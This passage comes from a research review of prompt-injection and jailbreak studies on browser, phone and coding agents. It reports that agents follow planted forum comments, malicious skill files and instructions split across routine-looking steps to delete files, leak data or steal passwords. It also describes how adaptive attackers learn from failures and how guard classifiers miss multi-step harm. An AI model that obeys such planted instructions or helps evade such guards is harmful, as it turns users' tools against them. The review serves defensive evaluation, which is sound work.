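Attack success rose from 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 83% for Claude Opus 4.5, although both models followed almost the same share of the injections they reached. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded more often because it was better at finding the page with the injection and completing the attacker's task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed nearly every injection it read, but it often got lost or failed partway through. Claude Opus 4.6 also had a 50% attack success rate, but it recognised half of the injections as hostile and carried out the other half without failure. These rates cover only the most dangerous examples in the benchmark, so they don't describe the full set of 864.

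### Saban's audit

By 2026 many of the models in these studies were obsolete, and companies choosing an agent couldn't tell whether the published figures still applied. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested whether published attack techniques still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Most of the original attack texts were unavailable, so Saban wrote new ones by hand from the descriptions in four papers (RL-Hammer, WASP, TRAP and MUZZLE) and added many other attacks.

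The CUA-HandCrafted benchmark has eight purpose-built websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal. It has 24 multi-step tasks, six simpler reading tasks and 56 attack texts. The agent sees a screenshot and the accessibility tree. Each attack contains a marker, such as an invented employee number or web address, and a program checks whether the agent types the marker, visits the address or makes a change the user didn't ask for.

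Of the 793 episodes, or single runs, 635 used the older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. In 564 of these, the agents did the simple reading tasks, and about 6.5% of the attacks succeeded, nearly all by persuading the agent to stop early. The other 71 were multi-step episodes. The remaining 158 episodes used the newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Saban excludes 18 of these and reports no successes in the other 140. The formula for zero successes gives an upper bound of 2.60% on the true success rate.

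All 18 excluded episodes used one banking task. The balance on the page had changed during the experiment, so the stored answer was out of date and the program could no longer score the user's task correctly, but this doesn't affect the scoring of the attack. In two of the excluded episodes, one for each model, the agent read a notice telling it not to act and stopped without reporting the balance. Saban inspected both and found them consistent with a successful attack. The paper gives the results with and without these episodes, and including them seems fairer.

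The bound also depends on which episodes are included. The first two bounds in this table are Saban's, and the others come from applying the same formula to the paper's counts.

| Episodes counted | Successes | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, banking task excluded | 0 of 140 | 2.60% |
| Both models, banking task included | 2 of 158 | 4.49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 only, banking task excluded | 0 of 82 | 4.4% |
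| GPT-5.4 only, banking task excluded | 0 of 58 | 6.2% |
| Handwritten versions of published techniques | 0 of 40 | 8.8% |
| The same, where the agent completed the user's task | 0 of 28 | 12.3% |

The last row leaves out, among others, ten episodes in which GPT-5.4 ran out of steps on an email task. Four of the 140 episodes seem to have been control runs without an attack, but removing them raises the first bound only to 2.68%. All of these bounds assume that the episodes are independent, which is doubtful here.

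### The prompt comparison and the automated attacker

Developers can use an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's request, to warn it about injections. To find out whether the resistance came from such warnings, Saban tested four system prompts. One had no safety guidance, one told the agent to follow any instructions on the page, one was a standard prompt with warnings, and the strictest declared all page content untrusted. Sonnet 4.6 and the older Sonnet 4 resisted every attack and completed every task with all four prompts. Saban concludes that the resistance is in the models' weights.

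The experiment shows that these attacks can fail even without a safety prompt. But each model had only 24 episodes, or six per prompt if they were evenly divided, and zero successes in six is compatible with a true success rate of up to 46%. GPT-5.4 wasn't part of the comparison. An earlier run with a software bug recorded one success against Sonnet 4.6 with the barest prompt, but this didn't happen again after the bug was fixed. Since no attack succeeded with any prompt, the experiment couldn't have shown that a stricter prompt helps.

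Saban also ran a small automated attacker taken from AutoInject, a published attack system. It made five attempts at each of ten combinations of task and starting text, on both models, and failed all 100 times. The program changed part of the text between attempts, and its only feedback was whether the agent had complied. The agent never did, so the program had no way to favor versions that came closer, and its search was hardly better than random guessing. The run cost about $10. Saban warns that the result is not an upper bound on what the full AutoInject system, or any attacker with more attempts, could achieve.

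### A rerun of VPI-Bench

Saban also ran VPI-Bench's original pages on the two newer models in 50 more episodes. The models pursued the attacker's goal in one of 30 pop-up cases and five of 20 email and chat cases. When they did, they usually went to an outside website and got no further than the site's real login page. The rerun therefore measured attempts, some of which might have become thefts if the attacker had used a fake login page.

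Saban compares the one success in 30 with the 86% from 2024 and concludes that the newer models effectively stop pop-up attacks. The comparison is weak because the attacker in the 2024 study knew the user's request and VPI-Bench's attacker does not. VPI-Bench's own results are a better baseline, although the agent software differed. In those results, the computer use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 5.6% of the pop-up attacks on Amazon, 17.8% on Booking and 1.1% on the BBC. With one success in 30, the upper bound on the success rate is 17%, so the rerun can't show that the newer models are better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The later pop-up tests are stronger evidence of progress.

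### The same models fail on skill files

The audit also tested models outside the browser, as coding agents. These agents can load skill files, which contain instructions and commands for a particular kind of job, and developers often get these files from colleagues or public collections. In SkillBench, a companion benchmark, Saban gave the same two models malicious skill files along with harmless requests, such as saving and uploading recent changes to a program. A language model judged whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal, which was usually to steal passwords or code.

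The best method succeeded in all 40 episodes on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. The average success rate on Sonnet 4.6 was only 33.3%, because the two other methods tried on it failed in all 80 episodes. On GPT-5.4, the average over six methods was 66.8%. One attack text can work on a model every time while others with a similar purpose always fail. A benchmark that included only the two failed methods would have given Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score. *SkillJect* (2026), a separate study of malicious skill files, also found Sonnet 4.6 more resistant than the other models it tested, but not immune.

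The two benchmarks differed in more than the surface, meaning the kind of content that carries the attack, although Saban argues that only the surface changed. The browser attacks imitated other people's work, while the skill files came from a series of 54 numbered methods, of which the paper reports a subset. The scoring also differed. Most importantly, a skill file exists to tell the agent what to do, unlike a notice on a shop's website. Saban replies, correctly, that in both cases an innocent user encounters a stranger's hostile text, but the user has given the skill file an authority that the notice lacks.

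### Real resistance or familiar attacks?

One reading of the audit is that newer agents have learned to resist injections in general. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 withstood eight families of attack delivered in five ways, and Sonnet 4.6 did so even when its prompt told it to follow the page's instructions. *AgentDyn* (2026), which tests agents that call software functions, partly supports this reading. Standard attack templates succeeded at most 5% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks that the researchers adapted by hand to each scenario raised the highest rate only to 5.6%. If the models had merely memorised a few attack phrases and were still vulnerable to others, the adapted attacks should have succeeded more often, unless they were poorly designed.

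Saban thinks the models have instead learned to reject familiar wording on a familiar surface. Researchers and developers have studied browser attacks for years but have given malicious skill files little attention. Other tests of the same generation of models also found large differences between surfaces. In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect injections succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 9.5% to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied a system that lets webpages offer functions for agents to call. Attacks that relied on persuasive descriptions of those functions were mostly less effective on newer models, but attacks on the registration mechanism still worked 94% to 100% of the time.

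Wording can affect whether an attack succeeds, even when the attack surface stays the same. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Several defences reduced the success of VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which openly state the malicious task, to nearly zero. The researchers then wrote new pop-ups that look like routine website notices and hide the harmful link from view. Without a defence, these succeeded in 92.0% of runs with the computer use agent, and most of the same defences barely lowered that rate. A defence that passed the older benchmark could therefore fail against a new fixed set, even without an attacker adapting to it. The tests covered add-on defences on a weak model, so they only suggest what might happen with defences trained into a leading model.

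Saban also attributes the high success rates in earlier papers largely to machine-optimised text. That may explain the result of RL-Hammer, which trained a model to write its attacks and reported a 98% success rate against GPT-4o. It doesn't explain the results of the pop-up study or RedTeamCUA, whose texts were not optimised in this way. RedTeamCUA's result is especially hard to reconcile with this explanation because its handwritten template succeeded in half of the selected cases against Claude Opus 4.6, which is from the same generation as Sonnet 4.6. The audit includes no imitation of RedTeamCUA's attacks, although its conclusion lists them among the techniques tested.

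The attacks and tasks in the audit may also have been weak. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the attacks in all 65 of its multi-step episodes, although attacks had succeeded against Claude Opus 4, released alongside it, in 48% of the selected RedTeamCUA cases. If no attacks succeed against an older model, the test can't show that newer ones have improved. There is also no evidence that the imitations of published techniques would have worked on any model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the target of two of the original papers, had been withdrawn before Saban could test it. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all 20 attacks but completed only one of the 20 user tasks.

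Differences in what the user asked for probably explain part of the gap between the audit's results and RedTeamCUA's. RedTeamCUA had the user send the agent to a page for directions, so the agent had a reason to obey what it read there. The agents in the audit mostly filled in forms, replied to messages or bought things, and could ignore stray instructions and still do the task. In VPI-Bench's email tests, replying was far riskier than summarising, which fits this explanation.

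### What a fixed rerun can decide

Rerunning fixed attacks can show that particular texts rarely work on a particular agent doing particular tasks. The audit shows this for two models, which is good reason not to apply a success rate from 2024 to an agent released in 2026. It doesn't show whether the models resist attacks in general or are only familiar with these ones, because the skill files that succeeded differed from the browser attacks in surface, the authority of the text and where the text came from, all at once.

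Testers would have to vary one thing at a time on the same agent to separate these explanations. They could put the same text in a webpage and in a skill file, or compare old and new wording for the same goal on the same page. They would also need an older model on which the attacks are known to work. Much of the published work can no longer be tested this way with the original material. Saban found that four of the six audited papers had tested models that are no longer available and had not released their attack texts.

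## Experiments with automated attackers that learn from feedback

Several research groups have built programs that attack an agent, examine what went wrong and try again. Damianakis and Psounis note that such experiments are still in the minority.

The programs all run roughly the same loop. A language model writes an attack for a particular user task and harmful goal. The program puts the attack somewhere the threat model allows, runs the agent and scores the result. If the attack failed, the language model gets some information about the failure and writes a new version. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the attempt budget runs out.

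Xiong and colleagues built their program, SIR, to attack agents that control a whole desktop. *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) targets web agents, and *Mobile Probe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets agents that operate phones. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks meant to make models click in the wrong place. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests attacks on models that only read and write text. In all five studies the attacking model's weights stay fixed, so it improves only through what it reads between attempts. OpenAI instead trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, partly on computer use screenshots (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

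The five designs differ in what the attacker learns from a failure, whether it can use the lesson elsewhere, how often it may try and what counts as a success.

| Study | Feedback after a failed attempt | Lessons carried to other cases | Most attempts per case | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Screens, actions, returned reasoning, verdict | Yes, from failures | 10 | Attacker's goal and user's task both complete |
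| Syros and colleagues | The agent's exchanges with its model, a judge's diagnosis | No | Until the possible locations run out | Attacker's goal complete |
| Jin and colleagues | The agent's behaviour, graded on four levels | Yes, from successes | 15 | Attacker's goal complete, or a tap on "Accept" |
| Yang and colleagues | Where the model clicked | No | 15 | Click misses the right target |
| Jain and colleagues | The model's reply and its score | No | 15 | Output breaks the scenario's rules |

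### The SIR experiment

Xiong and colleagues drew 50 forum cases at random from RedTeamCUA, the benchmark in which a planted comment can lead to damage on the user's computer. The cases combine only two user requests, setting up a browser extension and setting up a terminal shortcut, with seven kinds of harmful goal, such as deleting a file, stopping a service or leaking data.

Grok 4.3 wrote the comments, starting from 11 general principles the researchers had drawn up. After each comment was posted, the agent had 50 steps to do the user's task, and scripts then checked the state of the machine. Unless both the attacker's goal and the user's task were complete, Grok used a condensed log of the run to identify the likely reason and write a general lesson. The program kept at most five lessons at a time and gave them to the attacker in every later attempt on any case, so a failure in one case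 could improve even the first attempt at the next.

For comparison, the researchers ran RedTeamCUA's handwritten template once per case. They also ran a version of their own attacker that had the 11 principles and up to ten attempts but did not learn from its failures. The table gives joint success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Agent | Fixed template, one attempt | Tailored attacks, up to ten attempts, no feedback | Tailored attacks, up to ten attempts, with feedback |
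|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% (8–29%) | 34% (22–48%) | 54% (40–67%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% (1–14%) | 10% (4–21%) | 24% (14–37%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% (0–7%) | 8% (3–19%) | 28% (18–42%) |

The intervals are wide because there were only 50 cases. The difference between the first and last columns is more certain because both attacks were tested on the same cases. On Opus 4.8, the full attacker succeeded in 11 cases where the template failed, and the reverse happened in one. This difference has a p-value of 0.006, or 0.025 after correcting for nine such comparisons. On Gemini, the corresponding counts were 14 and 0.

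These tests treat the cases as independent, but they are not fully independent, because the attacker carries lessons from one case to the next and all the cases share two user requests. The order of the cases may also have affected which lessons the attacker learned. Xiong and colleagues leave repeated runs in a different order to future work.

Success also depended on the attacker's goal. File deletion worked in 50% of 14 cases on Opus 4.6, 36% on Opus 4.8 and 29% on Gemini. Data leaks worked in 20%, 10% and 10% of ten cases, respectively.

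### How much of the gain comes from feedback

The fixed template had one attempt, while the full attacker had up to ten. Xiong and colleagues argue that repeating the template would gain nothing because its text never changes, but an agent can respond differently to the same text. If every case had an independent 4% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts with the template would succeed in 34% of cases, more than the full attacker's 24% on Opus 4.8. The chances of success are probably concentrated in a few cases, so the real gain would be smaller, but measuring it would require running the template ten times.

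On Opus 4.6, repetition can't be the main explanation. The full attacker averaged 1.2 attempts in the 27 cases where it succeeded, so at least 21 of those successes came on the first attempt. That is at least 42% of all cases, compared with 16% for the template. The averages were higher on Opus 4.8 (3.2 attempts) and Gemini (2.7), so extra attempts mattered more there.

The version without feedback is a fairer control because it also had up to ten attempts. Feedback added ten successful cases over that version on Opus 4.6, seven on Opus 4.8 and ten on Gemini. Xiong and colleagues give confidence intervals for this comparison but no paired test. The seven extra cases on Opus 4.8 would be statistically significant if the full attacker succeeded in every case that the other version did (p = 0.016), but not if it failed in two of those cases and succeeded in nine others (p = 0.065). The gain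 is more convincing because it appeared on all three agents.

Even this control doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback. The researchers matched the number of times the attackers could run the target agent, but not the number of other model calls. After every failure, the full attacker made two extra calls to analyse the log and propose a lesson. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra calls themselves rather than the information in the log. A third version of the attacker could test this by making the same two calls without access to the log.

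Feedback and computing power don't guarantee a strong attack. Xiong and colleagues adapted MUZZLE to their setting and let it run the target agent ten times per case. Before each run, it could also test up to ten drafts on the underlying model alone. MUZZLE succeeded in 14% of cases on Opus 4.6, 8% on Opus 4.8 and 6% on Gemini. The Opus 4.6 result is slightly worse than that of a single attempt with the handwritten template. However, the adaptation put MUZZLE at a disadvantage by restricting it to one particular forum comment, when its designers had built it to choose its own location.

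StepJack, a third automated attack, does all its refinement beforehand and runs against the target agent only once. It succeeded in 10%, 12% and 14% of cases on the same three agents, and did better than the adapted MUZZLE on the two newer ones without any feedback from them. The strict scoring also widened SIR's lead over StepJack. On Opus 4.8, SIR's joint success rate was 24%, compared with 12% for StepJack. If the user's task is left out of the scoring, StepJack's rate rises to 18% and SIR's stays at 24%.

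### Attacks without access to the target

SIR's attacker gets more feedback than a stranger on a forum would. But anyone can set up a practice agent by paying for access to the model. The results are still relevant to real attacks if what an attacker learns from a practice agent also works on agents the attacker can't observe.

Xiong and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first gave two lessons learned on Opus 4.6, one at a time, to an attacker that faced the other agents without feedback. On Opus 4.8, the success rate rose from 10% to 16% with one lesson and to 14% with the other. On Gemini, it rose from 8% to 18% and 12%, respectively. These gains are two to five cases out of 50, so they could be due to chance.

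The other test used 50 new cases built on a third user request, to install a software package. The attacker had one attempt per case and no feedback. With the lessons from the earlier cases, its success rate rose from 28% to 48% on Opus 4.6, from 12% to 20% on Opus 4.8 and from 6% to 26% on Gemini. This is better evidence of a practical threat, because the attacker reached these rates with a single comment per case, written without seeing the target's response. The new cases were still similar to the old ones, since they used the same forum and the user again asked the agent to set something up by following a post.

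The researchers tested the models by connecting their own software to the models' developer interfaces. Finished products may have further safeguards. For Gemini, the researchers left Google's injection detection at its "default opt-in setting", which probably means it was off.

### Web agents

MUZZLE automates the choice of where to put the injection, which the designers of most benchmarks make by hand. The program first monitors the agent as it does the user's task and ranks the places it visits where an ordinary user could write. It then writes an injection and tests it on the underlying model, then on the whole agent. If the attack fails, a judge model assesses whether the agent ignored the injection or never encountered it, and the program changes the wording or the location accordingly. During this search the attacker can read the traffic between the agent and its model, but the finished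 attack needs only an ordinary account on the site.

Syros and colleagues tested two open-source web agents in a sandbox of linked websites, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B. They report 44 successful attacks, which is the number of successful runs out of 100 in their tables. Three of the 44 began on one site and caused harm on another, which the agent logged into with the user's stored password.

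Many agents adopted the attacker's goal and then failed or stopped. With GPT-4o and the Browser Use framework, the agent adopted the goal in 43 of 55 runs and completed it in 18. GPT-4o often returned to the user's task partway through the attack, especially before an irreversible step, whereas GPT-4.1 almost always continued once it had started.

Syros and colleagues also compared their attacks with the fixed template from WASP, an earlier benchmark. Their attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and the template in 20%. This comparison favours the adaptive attack, because they chose goals for which the search had already found a working attack and then ran each one ten times. The 86.7% therefore measures how often a working attack succeeds again, while the 44 successes in 100 runs better indicate how often the search finds one. None of the agents had a dedicated defence against injections, and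 the models were older than those in the SIR experiment, which may help explain why the adapted MUZZLE did so much worse there.

### Phone agents

A fixed attack can't test an agent that never encounters it, and Jin and colleagues measured how often this happens on phones. When a person with a background in security research chose the attack locations in advance, the three agents didn't encounter the attack in 12.0% to 22.9% of cases. The rate was highest for the weakest agent, which often lost its way. When a program chose the location after watching each agent do the task, the rate fell to between 3.6% and 6.0%.

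The benchmark has 83 cases in 12 Android apps. In 44 of them, the attack is text in ordinary content such as an email or a product page. In the other 39, it is a fake dialog box inside a tampered app. The adaptive attacker had up to 15 runs per case and kept a memory of attacks that had worked in earlier cases. Templates from older benchmarks, placed in the same locations, succeeded in 6.8% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34.5% on GUI-Owl, a small model that can run on a phone. The adaptive attacker succeeded in 85.1% of cases on both models.

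An older automated method with the same 15 runs succeeded in 56.6% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 77.5% on GUI-Owl, so the measured risk depended greatly on the choice of adaptive attacker. Without the revision step, the new attacker's success rate on Gemini fell from 85.1% to 28.5%. This reduced version may not have had 15 attempts, so the loss of feedback may not explain the whole drop.

The scoring favored the attacker more than in the SIR experiment. With a fake dialog, a tap on the "Accept" button counted as a success whether or not any harm followed. Some text attacks aimed to stop the user's task, and they counted as successful if the agent didn't complete it. But Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 45% of the tasks with no attack, so some ordinary failures may have been counted as successful attacks. Similar errors would also have raised the templates' success rates, which stayed low on Gemini,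 so the scoring can't explain the whole gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

### Misleading interface elements

Yang and colleagues studied an attack that contains no instructions, so a model trained to reject hostile instructions would not find any in it. A program adds harmless icons to a screenshot and asks a model where it would click to carry out a given step. The program cannot use icons that cover the right button or look almost identical to it. For up to five rounds, it tries three versions of the screenshot, keeps the one that misleads the model most, and adds more icons to it.

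The researchers tested 19 models on up to 885 screenshots, counting only those on which the model had clicked correctly before the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most robust of the nine models in their main comparison. With the optimised icons, it missed the right target on about 22% of the screenshots, compared with about 3% when the program placed a similar number of icons at random. For GUI-Owl-7B, an older and weaker relative of the phone model, the rates were about 51% and 23%. The random icons serve as a rough control for repetition, so the extra misses must come largely from the choice and placement of the icons. Sonnet 4.6 also clicked on one of the optimised icons in about 15% of cases, whereas models almost never clicked on the random ones.

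The attack transferred well between models. The program learned by attacking one of two models, and for most targets the choice of model changed the success rate by no more than about two percentage points.

A missed click on one screenshot is far from a completed harmful task. In real use, the agent would see the next screen and might correct its mistake. The attacker also has to know where the right button is and be able to place icons anywhere on the screen, which few attackers could do in someone else's program. The experiment shows that such icons can make a model click in the wrong place, but it does not estimate how often an attacker could cause damage this way.

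### First attempts and later attempts in a text-only test

The clearest evidence that an attacker benefits from remembering its failures comes from a test without a graphical interface. Jain and colleagues wrote 21 scenarios in which a model does a job such as scoring vendors or answering support tickets, and an attacker controls part of what it reads. The model has no tools and takes no real actions. A script checks the model's output for a violation, such as a leaked password or a forbidden approval. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, but the target started afresh each round.

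| Target | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising at round 15. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues for ICML, a machine learning conference, gave slightly higher rates of 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. The first-round rates were low partly because the researchers had revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The table therefore exaggerates how much a test with one attempt would miss in general.

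To separate the effect of memory from that of repeated attempts, the researchers ran three of the scenarios with two kinds of attacker. Both had 15 attempts, but only one could see its earlier attempts and the target's replies. The attacker with memory succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the attacker without memory never succeeded. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but three scenarios are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

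In another small experiment, giving the target a memory of earlier rounds cut the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. When the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a target with a memory, the rate fell to 15%. The version with memory is closer to a user who keeps pressing an agent in a single conversation. An agent that reads a planted comment usually has no memory of other agents' encounters with it, so the version without memory better matches that situation.

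The researchers also replayed 62 successful attack sequences unchanged. The sequences worked again on the same model in 67% of trials but on other models in only 12%. Transfer between models was very uneven. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. SIR's lessons may carry over better than fixed sequences because the attacker uses them to write a new text for each case.

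### How Saban's zeros fit with these results

Excluding one faulty banking task, no attack succeeded against the two newer models in Saban's browser benchmark. SIR's joint success rates ranged from 24% to 54%, but the two tests were very different.

| Test | Agents | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saban, handwritten | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Many texts on eight websites | 0 of 140 episodes |
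| Saban, automated | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Random changes to a text, five attempts, pass or fail as feedback | 0 of 20 combinations of task, text and model |
| Xiong and colleagues, fixed | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash | One template in a forum comment, one attempt | 8, 2 and 0 of 50 cases |
| Xiong and colleagues, adaptive | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash | New texts based on analysis of failures, up to ten attempts | 27, 12 and 14 of 50 cases |

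In the third row, the fixed template failed in all 50 cases on Gemini and in 48 on Opus 4.8, much as Saban's handwritten texts failed on other models. The adaptive attacker then succeeded in 14 of the same cases on Gemini and 12 on Opus 4.8. An agent can therefore resist nearly every handwritten attack in a test and still be vulnerable to attackers who revise their attacks.

The two experiments differ in more than revision. Even the fixed template succeeded in 16% of cases on Opus 4.6, and the lower end of that confidence interval, 8%, is above the 4.4% upper bound for Saban's handwritten attacks on Sonnet 4.6. The two models come from the same generation but may not be equally resistant. The setting of the SIR experiment was also more dangerous, because the user sent the agent to a forum post for directions and the agent had a terminal to carry them out in, while Saban's agents could act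 only in a browser.

Saban's automated attacker was also much weaker than SIR. Saban's attacker had no successes in ten combinations per model, but its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, which is more than SIR achieved on either of the newer agents. Saban names the full AutoInject system, which trains its attacking model, as the most likely to succeed where the reduced version didn't.

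Saban gives two explanations, familiar wording in the audit and machine-optimised text in earlier studies, and the SIR results support the first more than the second. SIR's attacker was a general-purpose model with no special training, and it wrote readable English that looked like ordinary forum advice. If wording is what matters, an attacker can find effective wording without reinforcement learning.

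Both models that Saban tested failed in other experiments described here. In a test with no screen, GPT-5.4 had broken the rules of its scenario in none of 315 contests after the first round and in 30 after the fifteenth. Sonnet 4.6 clicked in the wrong place because of misleading icons, without following anyone's instructions. None of these studies ran an attacker like SIR on Saban's websites. Doing so would show whether Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are hard to manipulate on tasks of that kind or whether Saban's attacks were too weak.

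## Jailbreaks when the user is the attacker

A malicious user gives the agent its task directly, whereas someone who plants text on a forum has to hijack an agent that is working for somebody else. The malicious user also sees every screen and reply, and can split a harmful job into steps that look like ordinary work. After a refusal, the user can start a new conversation, in which the agent usually has no record of the old one.

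Some protections against injection don't help when the user is the attacker. A defence that checks whether an action serves the user's task will let harmful actions through, because the task itself is harmful. Confirmation steps fail too, because a malicious user would approve them. Safety then depends mainly on the model's refusals and any monitoring by the company that runs it.

A model that refuses a request in conversation may still carry it out with a mouse and keyboard. Yang, Shao and colleagues' *RiOSWorld* (2025) tested agents on 492 fixed tasks on OSWorld's virtual desktop. In 238 of them, the risk comes from the user's own request. Averaged over ten models, the agents set out to take the risky action in 81.33% of these runs and completed it in 59.07%. The models are now obsolete, and some of the requests show carelessness rather than malice, such as publishing a project that contains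 private passwords. The researchers also removed tasks that rarely led to harm. They did not test the same models in chat, so the high rates don't show how many of these requests the models would have refused there.

### AgentHazard: harm spread over several steps

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on harmful tasks in which no single request looks harmful. Each of its 2,653 cases combines a harmful goal, such as stealing data or destroying files, with a series of requests that resemble routine technical work. A language model generated more than 8,000 candidate cases. The researchers discarded those that did not run properly on two agents, then had the rest checked by other models and finally by people. This selection may have favoured cases that agents tend to carry out.

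The researchers ran fixed attacks in three frameworks, which connect a model to its tools. One was Anthropic's Claude Code, but no Claude model was tested. The models came from the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families, and most are openly available. The agents worked largely with files and a terminal, so the results provide little evidence about how agents behave when they click through windows. The table shows the share of cases in which a judge model found the agent's conduct harmful.

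| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

The framework mattered about as much as the model. Kimi-K2 did harm in a quarter of the cases in Claude Code and in nine tenths of them in IFlow. All six models did harm most often in IFlow, but neither of the other two frameworks was consistently safer than the other. Feng, Ding and colleagues suggest that system prompts, permissions and the handling of tools explain the differences. Failure to complete the tasks could also explain some of them. The researchers report no refusal rates, so Qwen2.5-72B may have refused most cases in Claude Code or may have failed to complete them. It did harm in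 80.5% of the cases in IFlow, so the model itself is unlikely to be cautious.

The judge also assessed runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after each successive request. The share of harmful runs rose from 29.9% after the first request to 68.1% after the third in OpenClaw, from 23.5% to 67.6% in IFlow, and only from 33.5% to 45.0% in Claude Code. A test that stopped after the first request would have found fewer than half as many harmful runs as the full test in OpenClaw and IFlow, and about three-quarters as many in Claude Code. The pattern is more trustworthy than the exact numbers, because the final rates for IFlow and Claude Code are about 10 to 15 points below those in the main results, and the paper does not explain why.

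Guard models, small classifiers that flag unsafe text, missed most of these cases. Their input included only the user's requests, not the agent's actions. Given the first request alone, none of the four guards flagged more than 4.11% of cases. Given all the requests together, the best, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged 27.03%, and three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 15% to 17%. The largest Qwen3Guard has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest and did no better, so the low rates are more likely due to a lack of suitable training examples than a lack of capacity.

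The judge had an easier job than the guards because it was given the harmful goal in advance and could read everything the agent did. A monitor that watches the agent's actions might therefore catch more than these guards did, though it would not be given the goal. The experiment also included no harmless tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the guards would interrupt an honest programmer.

### Automated jailbreaks in chat

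Tests on chat models show what a persistent user can gain by revising requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks. The targets had no tools and returned only text.

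Two of the four attack methods use feedback. One repeatedly revises a request based on the replies, and the other searches a tree of versions, dropping the weak branches. The third rewrites each request once, and the fourth applies six fixed templates.

| Method | Feedback | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated revision (part of the requests) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
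| Single rewrite | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

These rates depend heavily on the judging. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes, which a panel of five models from five companies then reviewed. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of the five rated the reply harmful. For repeated revision on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the apparent successes, so the success rate would have been about 49% with the scorer alone, instead of 7.66%. The panel did not review attacks that the scorer missed, and nobody has checked a large sample of the panel's verdicts by hand.

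The fixed templates did far worse than the methods with feedback, but the table exaggerates the gap because each template counts as a separate attempt, while a tree search that sends many versions of a request counts as one. If the 80 successful template attacks on Opus 4.8 all involved different requests, the templates together succeeded on 1.0% of the requests, which is still far below 8.52%.

Feedback may not explain all of the rest. About half of the successful tree searches on each Fable model succeeded at the first of three steps, when the attacker had learned little or nothing from refusals. On Fable 5.1, a single rewrite did almost as well as the full search, so tailoring the attack to the request seems to have mattered more than learning from the replies.

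Fable 5.1 appears less resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, Fable 5. Across the two methods that Franco ran on all three models, the attack success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. But a newer model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. Fable 5 is the most resistant under every judging rule, and the order of the other two depends on the rule. If one judge's vote is enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 is the least resistant.

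Fable 5's low attack success rate is partly due to empty replies, which it returned for 43.9% of the attacks, compared with 9.0% for Opus 4.8. When the models answered, tree search succeeded about equally often on both, at 9.7% and 10.1%.

### Anthropic's tests of malicious computer use

Anthropic tests misuse by giving agents with both graphical and command-line tools 112 harmful tasks in a sandbox. The tasks involve surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, or large-scale abuse. A separate test gives a coding agent 61 malicious requests, ten times each. The table combines results from Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 (June) and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September). Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

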